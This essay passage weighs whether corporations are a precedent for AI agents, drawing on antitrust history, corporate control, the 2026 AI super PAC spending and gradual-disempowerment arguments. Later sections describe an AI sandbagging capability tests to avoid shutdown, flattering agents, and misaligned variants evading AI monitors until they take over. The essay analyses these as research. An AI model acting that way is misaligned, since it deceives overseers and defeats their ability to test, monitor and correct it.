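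States have sometimes acted faster against companies closer to home. By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined roughly 90 percent of American oil. In 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust through which Rockefeller and his partners ran the group. They reorganised, and in 1899 they put the group under a holding company in New Jersey. Standard Oil thus made the kind of exit that Lent describes, from one American state to another.

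It didn't work against the federal government, whose law applied in both states. The government sued Standard Oil in 1906 under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve the group. Standard Oil split into thirty-four companies, and each shareholder received a proportionate stake in them. The price of those stakes soared, and Rockefeller, who owned about a quarter of the stock, became much richer, as Ron Chernow recounts in his biography *Titan* (1998).

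So the public regained some control over a corporation that had never escaped its largest owner. The case also suggests that, to win, a state needs a law that reaches every place the company could go. Even then, the break-up came twenty-one years after the act was passed, and by that time Standard Oil had already lost part of the market to new competitors. A delay that long would do much more harm if companies could reorganise themselves in an afternoon.

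### Owners who don't control

In 1932, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, the classic study of the second kind of escape. They examined the 200 largest American corporations outside banking, which held nearly half of all non-banking corporate wealth, and asked who had the practical power to choose each board. In some corporations, a family or partnership owned most of the shares. In others, a minority holding was large enough for control, or a legal device such as non-voting stock gave control to a few people.

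In the remaining companies, ownership was so scattered that no shareholder had much influence. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held about a third of one percent of its stock. When thousands of people each own a tiny stake, none gains enough from good management to justify the effort of organising the others, so most sign whatever voting form the managers send them. Berle and Means classified 44 percent of the companies, with 58 percent of the group's combined wealth, as under management control.

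The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin questioned those percentages in 1974, pointing out that Berle and Means had firm evidence of management control for only 22 percent of the companies. They had inferred it for the others because they couldn't find a controlling owner, but a wealthy family could hide its holdings behind trusts and nominees.

Managers nonetheless have a great deal of freedom. Pagano notes that courts traditionally don't second-guess business decisions that managers make in good faith and within their duties, which shields most decisions from review. A shareholder who opposes a new factory can vote against the directors or sell her shares, but she usually can't get a judge to block it.

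Shareholders have regained some control since 1932. Corporate raiders showed in the 1980s that they could buy a badly run company and dismiss its managers. Pension funds and index funds now hold stakes large enough to make chief executives listen to them. Boards also moved towards the stock-based pay that O'Reilly criticises, which tied chief executives' wealth more closely to shareholders' gains. Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy calculated in 1990 that a typical American chief executive gained only $3.25 when shareholders gained $1,000.

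Berle and Means documented a shift of power from owners to managers, who are also people. It would be a precedent for AI agents if power could shift to software in the same way. Their study is worrying because the managers didn't have to seize power. Shareholders still had the legal right to replace them but rarely used it, since each shareholder had little to gain from paying attention.

### Whose preferences policy follows

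If corporations had escaped public control, one might expect government policy to follow their wishes instead of the voters'. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested something close to this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among Americans at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

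They then estimated the effect of each group's preferences while holding the others constant. The preferences of the affluent had a large effect. When one in five affluent people favoured a change, the government adopted it about 18 percent of the time, and when four in five did, about 45 percent. Interest groups also influenced policy, business groups more than groups with mass memberships. The preferences of the average citizen had almost no effect of their own.

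Newspapers reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, objected to the causal claim. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so it is very hard to separate their influence statistically, and Bashir argued that the method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income Americans. It is easier to measure who wins when the two groups disagree. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* (2016), the political scientist J. Alexander Branham found that the groups rarely disagree, and that when they do, the outcome is "basically a coin flip". In the version he published with two colleagues in 2017, majorities of the two groups disagreed on 185 of the 1,779 policies, and the affluent got their way on 53 percent of those.

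Peter Enns has since found a more basic problem in an influential study that Gilens published in 2005, which looked only at policies where rich and poor disagreed. Enns describes it in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”* (2026), an exchange on the blog of the statistician Andrew Gelman. A reader of the blog supplied a small example that makes the point clear. Suppose lawmakers give rich and poor equal weight, so that a policy's chance of passing is simply the average of the two groups' support:

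| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a researcher drops A and D because the groups agree on them, only B and C remain. Support among the poor rises from 30 percent to 70 percent from B to C, but the chance of passing stays at 50 percent. Lawmakers therefore appear to ignore the poor even though they give the poor equal weight.

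The example doesn't account for every advantage of the rich, because in B and C they look just as powerless as the poor, whereas in Gilens's data they did not. Enns found that a proposal is more likely to become law when the affluent like it more than others do, although he doubts that this amounts to an advantage. Gelman suspects that the rich still have disproportionate influence overall. Both agree that these surveys can't measure the opinions of the very rich, since someone at the 90th percentile of income is usually not that wealthy.

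The evidence therefore supports unequal public control much better than no public control. It is also mostly about affluent people, so it has no bearing on whether corporations have escaped control by all humans. Gilens and Page suggested that ordinary citizens often get what they want only because richer people happen to want it too, which political scientists call democracy by coincidence. This is hard to distinguish from real control until the two groups want different things. If AI agents changed what the owners of wealth wanted from government, ordinary people might find that they had less influence than they seemed to have.

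### Why companies die

Evidence on how long companies last seems to count against Lent's description of corporations as immortal. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies whose shares traded publicly in North America between 1950 and 2009. They treated a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales, and used methods from medical statistics to allow for companies that were still reporting sales when the data ended.

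They found that a company's risk of dying hardly depends on its age. About half of any group of listed companies disappear within roughly ten and a half years, then half of the survivors in the next ten and a half, and so on. The share still alive after *t* years is approximately

2^(−t/10.5).

This gives a company about a one in 700 chance of lasting a century on the stock market. The yearly risk of leaving the market was similar across industries, at about 6 or 7 percent for banks and manufacturers alike.

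Few corporations therefore last long, although the law allows them to exist forever. That makes it harder for any one of them to become a lasting power outside human control. However, the most common reason they disappeared was merger or acquisition, after which a company's factories, patents and employees usually carry on under another corporation's name. Runciman's point about copying also applies here. Because people can reproduce the corporate form cheaply, it can outlast any particular company, just as a species can flourish while its members live short lives.

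Rivals and buyers, not the public, brought about most of these deaths. The study is therefore good evidence that competition stops individual companies from entrenching themselves, but it provides almost no evidence on whether shareholders, voters or anybody else controls the corporate economy as a whole. It gives some support to Hanson's hope that AI ventures will stay small relative to the world, but not to the hope that people will direct them.

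### AI money in the elections of November 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested public control of corporations, because companies and investors with a direct stake in AI law spent heavily to get their preferred lawmakers elected. They spent mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

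The money came from two opposing sides. The largest network on the industry side, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national standard in place of state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. On the other side, the Public First network wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $27.9 million spent by the industry side and $44.4 million by groups that wanted more safety rules or wanted to punish candidates close to the industry.

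Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the vote that the industry's committees had failed. Two committees with links to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Hashim described this as the network's only competitive race, but Gage counts two more, in Montana and North Carolina, which the network also lost. The network backed a winner in Florida, Jared Moskowitz, whose race Sataua lists among the most competitive.

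The safety side's record was mixed. Gage reports that the Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than forty House seats that year, so the results would have been roughly the same without its support. Its most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June, where Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

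Counting election wins and losses would miss some of the influence that political spending buys. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found shortly before the vote that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the rest went to primaries, where fewer people vote. Cryptocurrency companies, whose methods the AI networks copied, also give money to candidates who are sure to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes this as a way to reward loyalty and produce an impressive success rate. She argues that much of the industry's leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of its money. That fear can affect how lawmakers vote on a bill even when the spending doesn't change who wins an election.

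Members of Congress probably became less afraid of the crypto committees in 2026. In 2024 the main crypto committee took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning to the Senate, but he won. Hashim expects members to be less afraid of the AI committees too, and thinks a strong AI law has become much more likely, although it would still need the president's signature.

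It is less clear that voters were judging AI. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But such polls let people name as many major factors as they like, so Hashim's reading seems safer.

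The local ballot measures are clearer evidence, because they were directly about data centres. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41, so the public's explicit control worked despite the industry's money. But a town can only keep a data centre out of that town, and Hashim quotes Elon Musk responding to the results by saying that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing".

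## The view that humans kept their place because corporations needed them

Ballot measures are explicit control in plain view. Kulveit and colleagues think that something less visible has done more to keep large institutions serving people, which is that the institutions couldn't run without them. Their argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve human interests, at least roughly.
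2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems rely on human work and thought.
3. A system that relies on AI instead will serve people less well.
4. AI may also pursue a system's existing targets more ruthlessly than human staff would, which widens any gap between those targets and what people want.
5. A system that stops serving people can draw others after it, since rich companies, for example, influence governments.
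6. People could therefore lose their influence little by little, perhaps permanently and, in the extreme case, to the point of extinction.

This can happen without any AI system lying or seeking power. A bank's AI traders beat human ones and a politician's AI advisers help her win, so rivals copy them. Later, if a board overrules its AI, the company's share price may collapse because the AI's strategy really was better, and officials may not understand the software behind a public service well enough to change it.

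The fourth claim is that human employees have other motives that limit how hard a corporation pursues its targets. Suppose a newspaper's owners judge it by clicks. Human editors chase clicks, but some of them also want to break an important story or keep the respect of their neighbours, so they pursue the target half-heartedly. An AI editor told to maximise clicks would not have these other motives to hold it back.

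### Why need might matter more than votes

Explicit control, such as voting, is infrequent and imprecise. A voter chooses between a few candidates every few years, whereas an employer that needs workers has to consider them every time it sets a wage or opens a site. Like strikes, explicit control also depends on people being needed. A boycott works only if the shop needs the shoppers' money, and a president who loses an election leaves partly because police officers and clerks would otherwise stop obeying him.

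Culture has faced a similar limit, because ideas have needed living people to carry them. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, numbered several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century and have almost died out. If AI systems could write, spread and act on a doctrine, it might flourish whether or not its human followers did. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, disputes much of the argument but considers this a great point.

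The protection people get from being needed is easy to overlook because it leaves no record. Parliament's archives contain every factory law, but company minutes don't record decisions not to starve the workforce, because nobody would have proposed it. No economy has run without people, so there is also nothing to compare with.

That also makes it hard to show that institutions' need for people has protected them more than law has. British mill owners in the 1830s needed children's labour badly, and it took an act of Parliament in 1833 to get children under nine out of most textile mills. That need gave the owners a reason to keep children working rather than send them to school. Implicit alignment may therefore better explain why institutions have kept people fed and employed than why they have treated them well.

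Because of the fifth claim, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could repair the losses one at a time. Suppose haulage companies replace their drivers with software. The drivers lose their wages, and their union loses the dues that paid for its lobbyists. The companies spend some of their extra profit on persuading legislators to loosen the rules for driverless lorries and on advertisements that make human drivers look reckless. With looser rules and a friendlier public, the companies can replace more people. The government might once have stepped in, but it has less reason to now that it collects more of its tax from the companies and less from the drivers.

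The same links could also help people keep their place. Davidson argues that if people still had most of the money, they would decide which films and newspapers made a profit, however many of them AI systems produced. Jan Kulveit has replied that this argument takes people's tastes as given, when culture largely forms them. Neither point settles whether the links would protect people's position or weaken it. That probably depends on how much money and power people had already lost when those effects began.

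### The battery company

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined how a company that makes batteries for electric cars might end up with no people. Almost everyone connected with the company wants something other than batteries.

| Person | What they want | What takes their place |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor | To improve human life through technology | An algorithm that optimises battery designs |
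| Workers | To support their families | Robots |
| Chief executive | A really big yacht | A superintelligent business program |
| Shareholders | A comfortable retirement | An investment fund run by an algorithm |
| Customer | To drive her child to soccer practice | Trucks that carry raw materials between companies |

The company's stated goal is always to make money, but what it has to do for people to achieve that changes. At first it can make a profit only by giving something to everyone in the table, such as a salary, a dividend or a battery that works. By the end it can make a profit without giving anything to anybody. Alexander then imagines that every other company has changed in the same way. Growth figures look excellent as algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies, which build mines, railways and robots for one another.

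So a corporation can stop serving people even if nobody corrupts its purpose. An auditor who checked the battery company each year would find it still pursuing profit, and its accounts would probably improve with every departure.

Employees also brought scruples that nobody had written into the company's goals. An engineer might refuse to hide a fire risk. Scott Alexander points out on Slate Star Codex that an automated company would have only the scruples somebody programmed into it. The political problem of regulating companies would then become the scientific problem of giving AI good values, which he considered a bad trade.

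Some of these replacements are much easier than others. Alexander called the first three good decisions for profit, and a company can make all of them itself. But it can't dismiss its shareholders, and it would give up human customers only if somebody else paid better. Alexander doubted that humans would disappear from those two roles except by accident. He also didn't expect the story to come true, because he thought superintelligence would probably upend the world before anyone could build an economy around it.

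### If need explains the past

If people kept their place because corporations needed them, the corporate precedent applies only to competitors that need people. We could then learn very little about the company at the end of Alexander's story from centuries of experience with companies like the original battery company. Both have the same legal form and goal, and they may compete equally hard, but people have never lived with a company that doesn't need them.

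How much need is enough? Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, answers this with a model in which humans and a population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. The AI cares nothing for humans. With human help, it produces an amount κ from each unit of resources it keeps, and without that help it produces only a fraction θ of κ. If humans take a share x, the AI gains from cooperating only when

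κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

The AI therefore never willingly gives up more than the fraction of its output that depends on people. If it could produce 70 percent as much without them, it would give up at most 30 percent of the resources. If humans need 20 percent to live as well as they did before AI, and this is also enough to keep them working, a bargain could leave both sides better off. Once the AI could produce 90 percent as much without people, it would give up at most 10 percent, so no such bargain would exist.

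The AI's capability, κ, cancels out, so in this model a very capable AI that needs people is less dangerous to them than a mediocre one that doesn't. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't derive, that AI's need for people will fall as its capability rises. That assumption could be false if new tasks for humans kept appearing.

People have a second source of leverage if they can hurt the AI. If the AI would lose a fraction γ of its maximum output in a conflict, the most it would concede rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. But γ measures the damage relative to the AI's output, so a strike or a power cut that would cripple a small AI economy might barely affect one a thousand times larger.

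But being needed doesn't guarantee humans a good bargain. Mohseni shows that if the AI can buy the same help from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no agreement. A single group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, could do very well while everyone else did badly.

One could go further and argue that the corporate record is a warning because corporations have harmed people most where they needed them least. The East India Company's rule in Bengal fits this pattern, but the people there also had no control over the Company, so their case can't separate the effects of being unneeded from those of being unable to vote or sue.

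Slavery doesn't fit this view well. The Royal African Company, chartered in its best-known form in 1672, shipped well over 100,000 enslaved Africans across the Atlantic to planters who depended completely on their labour, yet the enslaved people had no power to refuse. Being needed seems to protect only people who can withhold what others need from them, so the historical record is clearer evidence of the danger of being powerless than of being useless. If AI agents could do everyone's work, people would face both dangers, because they would no longer have any needed labour to withhold.

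The better examples of the effect of uselessness alone come from animals and cells. Mohseni, like Hanson, mentions the horses that motor vehicles replaced. He also cites *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe whose ancestors had a mitochondrion, the structure that supplies energy in most complex cells. The microbe lost it after acquiring another way to do an essential part of the mitochondrion's job. Horses and mitochondria never owned land or wrote laws, so people would begin from a much stronger position. Mohseni replies that once people had lost their leverage, any laws that still protected them would depend on whoever enforced those laws. If the enforcers were AI systems, people would be relying on those systems to care about them.

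### How well institutions serve people now

The first of the six claims looks generous given evidence that American policy follows the wishes of the affluent more closely than the average citizen's. Institutions may already serve many people badly, and citizens may already be losing the ability to correct them. If so, AI would speed up a decline that began without it. In PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults in the lowest band of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. Literacy is only a rough measure of whether people can influence a government, but people who can't read a government's decisions will find it hard to contest them.

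Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions have roughly served human interests, which is compatible with wars and pollution. These institutions were behind the long rise in incomes and life expectancy, so they probably weren't working against human interests on the whole.

The corporate precedent would be no more reassuring if people had little political power to begin with. If votes achieve less than is commonly thought, then corporations' need for workers must account for more of whatever protection people have. A woman on an average income may have almost no influence over Congress, but her employer has to pay her every month or she will leave. Automation threatens that protection, and she can't fall back on her vote.

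### Noticing and resisting

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. It portrays people as onlookers, although new machines have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička thinks future resistance could be stronger, since many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be good at organising. He also doubts that the decline would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions.

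Davidson adds that if people lost influence over many years, they could study the process as it happened and use AI to help them respond, whereas a sudden AI takeover might be over before anyone understood it.

People would probably notice if AI agents were displacing them. In 2026, American voters rejected nearly all of the data centres on the ballot. It is less clear that resistance would succeed. The Luddites lost, while Hollywood writers, who could shut down production because the studios still needed scripts, won limits on the use of AI. If resistance depends on people being needed, it will weaken as they become less needed, and even those who fully understand the problem may do so too late. Having different institutions in different countries would help only if the countries that kept people in charge could compete with those that didn't.

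People may also lose the skill to object. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a process in which institutions treat human deliberation as an expensive delay and hand more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions, until nobody is competent to challenge the results. An institution could prevent this by paying people to stay in practice, as airlines do when they train pilots to fly without the autopilot, but a competitor could save money by not doing so.

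Mohseni concludes that people should secure binding commitments while they can still stop the transition, because any promise they obtain later will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. He also warns against using capability alone to decide whether to halt AI development. If people announced that they would shut down any system above a certain level, a capable system that valued its own continuation would have a reason to underperform on capability tests, even if it meant no harm. The tests would then stop working just when people needed them. This differs from the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI systems needn't deceive anyone.

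### AI agents on people's side

The most serious objection is that people could tell aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what the people directing it want, to protect them. Davidson argues that humans would lose their wages but keep their capital. If AI systems owned nothing, all income would go to human owners, whose AI agents could invest it for them. Presidents and chief executives would have truthful, superhumanly capable advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power. Only a few dozen people might need to agree on a way to avoid this, and cooperation would be easier to sustain because they would deal with one another repeatedly. Davidson thinks everyone could still lose power in such a world, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among humans.

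Suppose two companies each tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible, but one requires human approval for every large decision. That company might seem likely to lose, because it would spend days on meetings that AI agents could simulate in seconds. Davidson replies that an owner can compete by letting AI agents make as much money as possible without oversight, and the money will still belong to the owner. This works if the agents are well aligned and the law keeps enforcing the owner's claim, though it would leave the owner with no experience of running anything.

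Kulveit's main reply to Davidson is that most AI agents will serve institutions, and that the people nominally in charge of an institution often serve it more than they direct it. People can also keep a formal right to power after losing the power itself. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could spend, but the present king has practically no say in what it does.

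English kings noticed that they were losing their power, however. Charles I fought a civil war to keep it and was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that people would lose power without noticing or resisting. Presidents and billionaires might have better advice than Charles did and fight as hard to keep their power.

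Ordinary people would have less leverage. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that a corporation can design its AI agents to share information and follow one strategy, while the personal agents of a million people would pursue different goals. For example, a tenant's agent might negotiate very well and still lose to a landlord whose agents were negotiating with every other tenant in the city.

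Keeping humans involved might not help much either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, discusses teams of humans and AI whose work no longer reflects the values people would have brought to it on their own. If such teams outcompete people working alone, a growing share of important work could drift away from human values even though every team still includes a human.

Competition could also favour misaligned agents. In another part of Mohseni's model, aligned AI variants leave some of their resources to humans and misaligned variants leave none. If variants multiply in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned ones spread unless they lose more to penalties, on average, than the aligned ones give away. Suppose aligned variants leave 10 percent to humans, and a misaligned variant loses 30 percent of its resources when monitors catch it. The monitors then have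 to catch more than a third of the misaligned variants to stop them from spreading. If the monitors are themselves AI agents from the same population, they catch a smaller share as misalignment spreads among them, and past a certain point the misaligned variants take over.

Davidson found the scenario more convincing when he tried to defend it himself. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models for sale. In this scenario, people buy agents that flatter them and get results, and come to prefer ones that don't dwell on the long-term consequences. They adopt beliefs that justify handing more over to AIs, such as the belief that making paperclips, if an AI wants to, is as good a use of resources as any other. A sensible minority keeps its investments and asks for the truth, but its share of the world's wealth shrinks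 each year.

He still thinks power would more likely concentrate in the small fraction of people who own capital or run governments and AI companies. Some humans would then remain in control, but everyone else could still be displaced, and the owners would decide whether that displacement was relative or absolute.

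## The view that corporations are too unlike AI agents to be a precedent

Unlike the three views so far, this one holds that corporations and AI agents are too different to compare. Its supporters think a company can do little that its own people couldn't do, and does it slowly, so we can learn almost nothing about living alongside AI agents from centuries of living alongside companies.

### What a company can't do

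Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, disputes the slogan that corporations are already superintelligent. A company greatly outperforms any individual at work it can divide among many people. No single Boeing engineer, for example, could design an airliner as good as the company's. But a company is only about as good as its best employee at work that can't be divided. If Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have picked its strongest player, who would still have lost to the world champion. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

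The article argues that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following, and its share price may fall as soon as it does something foolish. A company can reorganise its departments, but its thinking happens in its employees' brains, which it can't redesign or make run ten times faster. An AI system might be able to improve its own algorithms and add copies of itself that cooperate better than human colleagues do.

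Companies are also made up of people with lives of their own. Even a tobacco company's directors and staff would balk at a plan that killed everyone, including themselves. The law can punish them individually, so a chief executive who had a rival murdered might go to prison while the shareholders kept most of the gains.

Arbital classes "superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations" as a fallacy it calls "precedented therefore harmless." The fallacy is to assume that a new thing will be only as dangerous as a milder thing in the same broad category. Years of keeping house cats, for example, would not prepare someone to keep a tiger.

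The charge is fair against the simple argument from precedent, but less so against Hanson, whose forecast depends on conditions such as ventures staying small. The article also compares corporations with a single AI system whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips and which may be far ahead of its rivals. AI agents that compete on roughly equal terms wouldn't have that lead over one another, but they could still be much faster than companies, copy themselves, and have no humans inside to object.

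### The best of a thousand ideas

Robert Miles, the video maker, built a small model of how much a company gains from numbers when it can't divide the work. Everyone proposes one idea and the company uses the best. The quality of ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. With n people, the best idea scores on average

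100 + 20 × m(n),

where m(n) is the average highest value among n independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| People | m(n) | Average score of the best idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 |
| 7 billion | 6.4 | 228 |

In the video, Miles gives lower figures, about 107 for two people and 135 for a thousand, which fit a standard deviation of 10 to 12.

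Going from a hundred people to a thousand multiplies the salary bill by ten but adds only 15 points. A single AI system whose ordinary ideas scored 165 could match the thousand people.

Miles points out that even this is too generous to companies. The model treats people's ideas as independent, but colleagues often have the same training and read the same reports. If the quality of their ideas had a correlation of 0.5, the best of a thousand ideas would average about 146, which is lower than the average for the best of a hundred independent ideas. The model also assumes that the company can recognise its best idea. If managers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the idea they picked from a thousand independent ones would average about 132. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but it turned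 out to be a winning move. Miles argues that a company playing Go would almost certainly have rejected that move even if an employee had suggested it.

AI agents would also be limited by how similar their ideas are. A thousand copies of one model may well think more alike than a thousand employees, so they would gain less from numbers and depend more on the average quality of their ideas being high. Companies can also now use AI agents to propose ideas and choose among them, which Miles deliberately left out. A company that does this may no longer be limited by how well humans do either task, but it would also no longer be the kind of company that people have centuries of experience with.

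### Slow enough to govern

Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to complete one piece of work. Sending a hard drive by post has high throughput and high latency, because a huge amount of data arrives, but only after days. An old dial-up connection delivers the first few words almost immediately but might take months to deliver everything on the drive.

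Companies can achieve superhuman throughput by hiring more people. They can't reduce latency in the same way, because some steps have to wait for others. AISafety.info gives the example that no number of people could program an operating system in one minute. Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a fraction q of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest can't, the workers finish it faster than one person by a factor of

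1 / (1 − q + q/n).

If 90 percent of a job can be split among people, ten people finish about five times faster than one person, and a million people finish slightly less than ten times faster. In practice a company often takes longer than an individual would, because people have to meet and approve things.

Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control companies. Regulators are slow too, but they only have to keep up with the companies they regulate. If a regulator needs two years to bring a case, a company that needs a year to move its business into a new legal structure can do so twice in that time. An AI-run company that needed an hour could do it about 17,500 times.

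This exaggerates the problem, because much of what an AI-run company did would still be slow. It would have to wait for factories to be built and for officials to process its paperwork. Governments can also use automatic rules to respond to fast software. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading programs were selling rapidly to one another. A rule written beforehand at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. A person could not have decided to pause trading in time. Such rules work best against failures that people have foreseen.

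A law requiring a human signature on every major decision would keep AI-run companies slow enough to govern, because they would have to wait for a person to sign. It would also remove much of their advantage over ordinary companies, so their owners would have a reason to oppose the law or move somewhere without it.

### Whether competition ever bred companies

The argument from precedent is appealing partly because companies seem to compete so harshly. If competition tends to produce agents that push humans aside, one might expect it to have produced such companies by now.

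Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that competition is not enough to make anything evolve. He used an equation by George Price, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness.

Relative fitness is how many offspring something has compared with the average. The equation holds in this form only if offspring inherit the trait. Yudkowsky argued that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, but the survivors don't produce faithful copies of themselves. Much of a company's personality, he wrote, comes from its top executives, who can't be copied. He compared companies to stars. Stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be visible in the night sky, but new stars don't inherit long lives from the ones that lasted.

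The breeder's equation, which farmers and geneticists use, shows how much copying matters:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. Heritability, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference that reaches their offspring. Suppose companies score 50 on average for ruthlessness, and the ones that others copy score 60, a differential of 10. The next generation averages 51 if heritability is 0.1 and 60 if it is 1. If the differential stayed at 10 for ten generations, the averages would reach 60 and 150 respectively.

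The two equations are compatible. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) derives a fuller version of Price's equation, with a second term for changes between parent and offspring. When heritability is 0.1, selection adds 10 points and imperfect inheritance removes 9 of them.

Software, by contrast, can be copied exactly. A company that finds a profitable AI agent can run ten thousand identical copies the same day, whereas a company trying to copy a rival's culture may spend years on it and fail. Exact copying alone would soon stop evolution, though, because selection has no effect when all the agents are identical. Rapid evolution needs both accurate copying and a steady supply of new variants, and AI developers provide both.

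AI systems could also go through many more generations than corporations have. Yudkowsky thought corporations had gone through ten at most. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count each cycle of training and deployment as an AI generation and estimate that 25 to 120 of them fit into one human generation.

Yudkowsky may underrate how well companies can copy one another without having offspring. Restaurant chains open thousands of branches from the same manual, and consultants carry methods from one client to the next. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in 1982 that a firm's routines play the role of genes. Written procedures might therefore be quite heritable, though nobody seems to have measured how heritable ruthlessness is. But Yudkowsky is probably right that people designed most of what is complex about companies, and that bankruptcy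 then selected among them only weakly. If so, companies have hardly evolved, and their failure to evolve to do without humans is weak evidence about AI agents.

### Who chooses the survivors

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI agents. By "selfish" he meant that an agent spreads at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will then copy it.

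Selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, and Hendrycks argued that AI systems would have all three. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept this but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet people have bred many to be meek and obedient, often by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because humans decide which ones to release, copy and discard.

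Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition changes this. Airlines have competed hard while flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators punish airlines for accidents. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive lawsuits that contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that domesticated animals can be dangerous, since some people breed attack dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they went feral, meaning they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

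Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. They are less confident that the breeders will stay in control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might affect whether humans can control them, whereas selecting cows for milk doesn't affect whether farmers can control cows.

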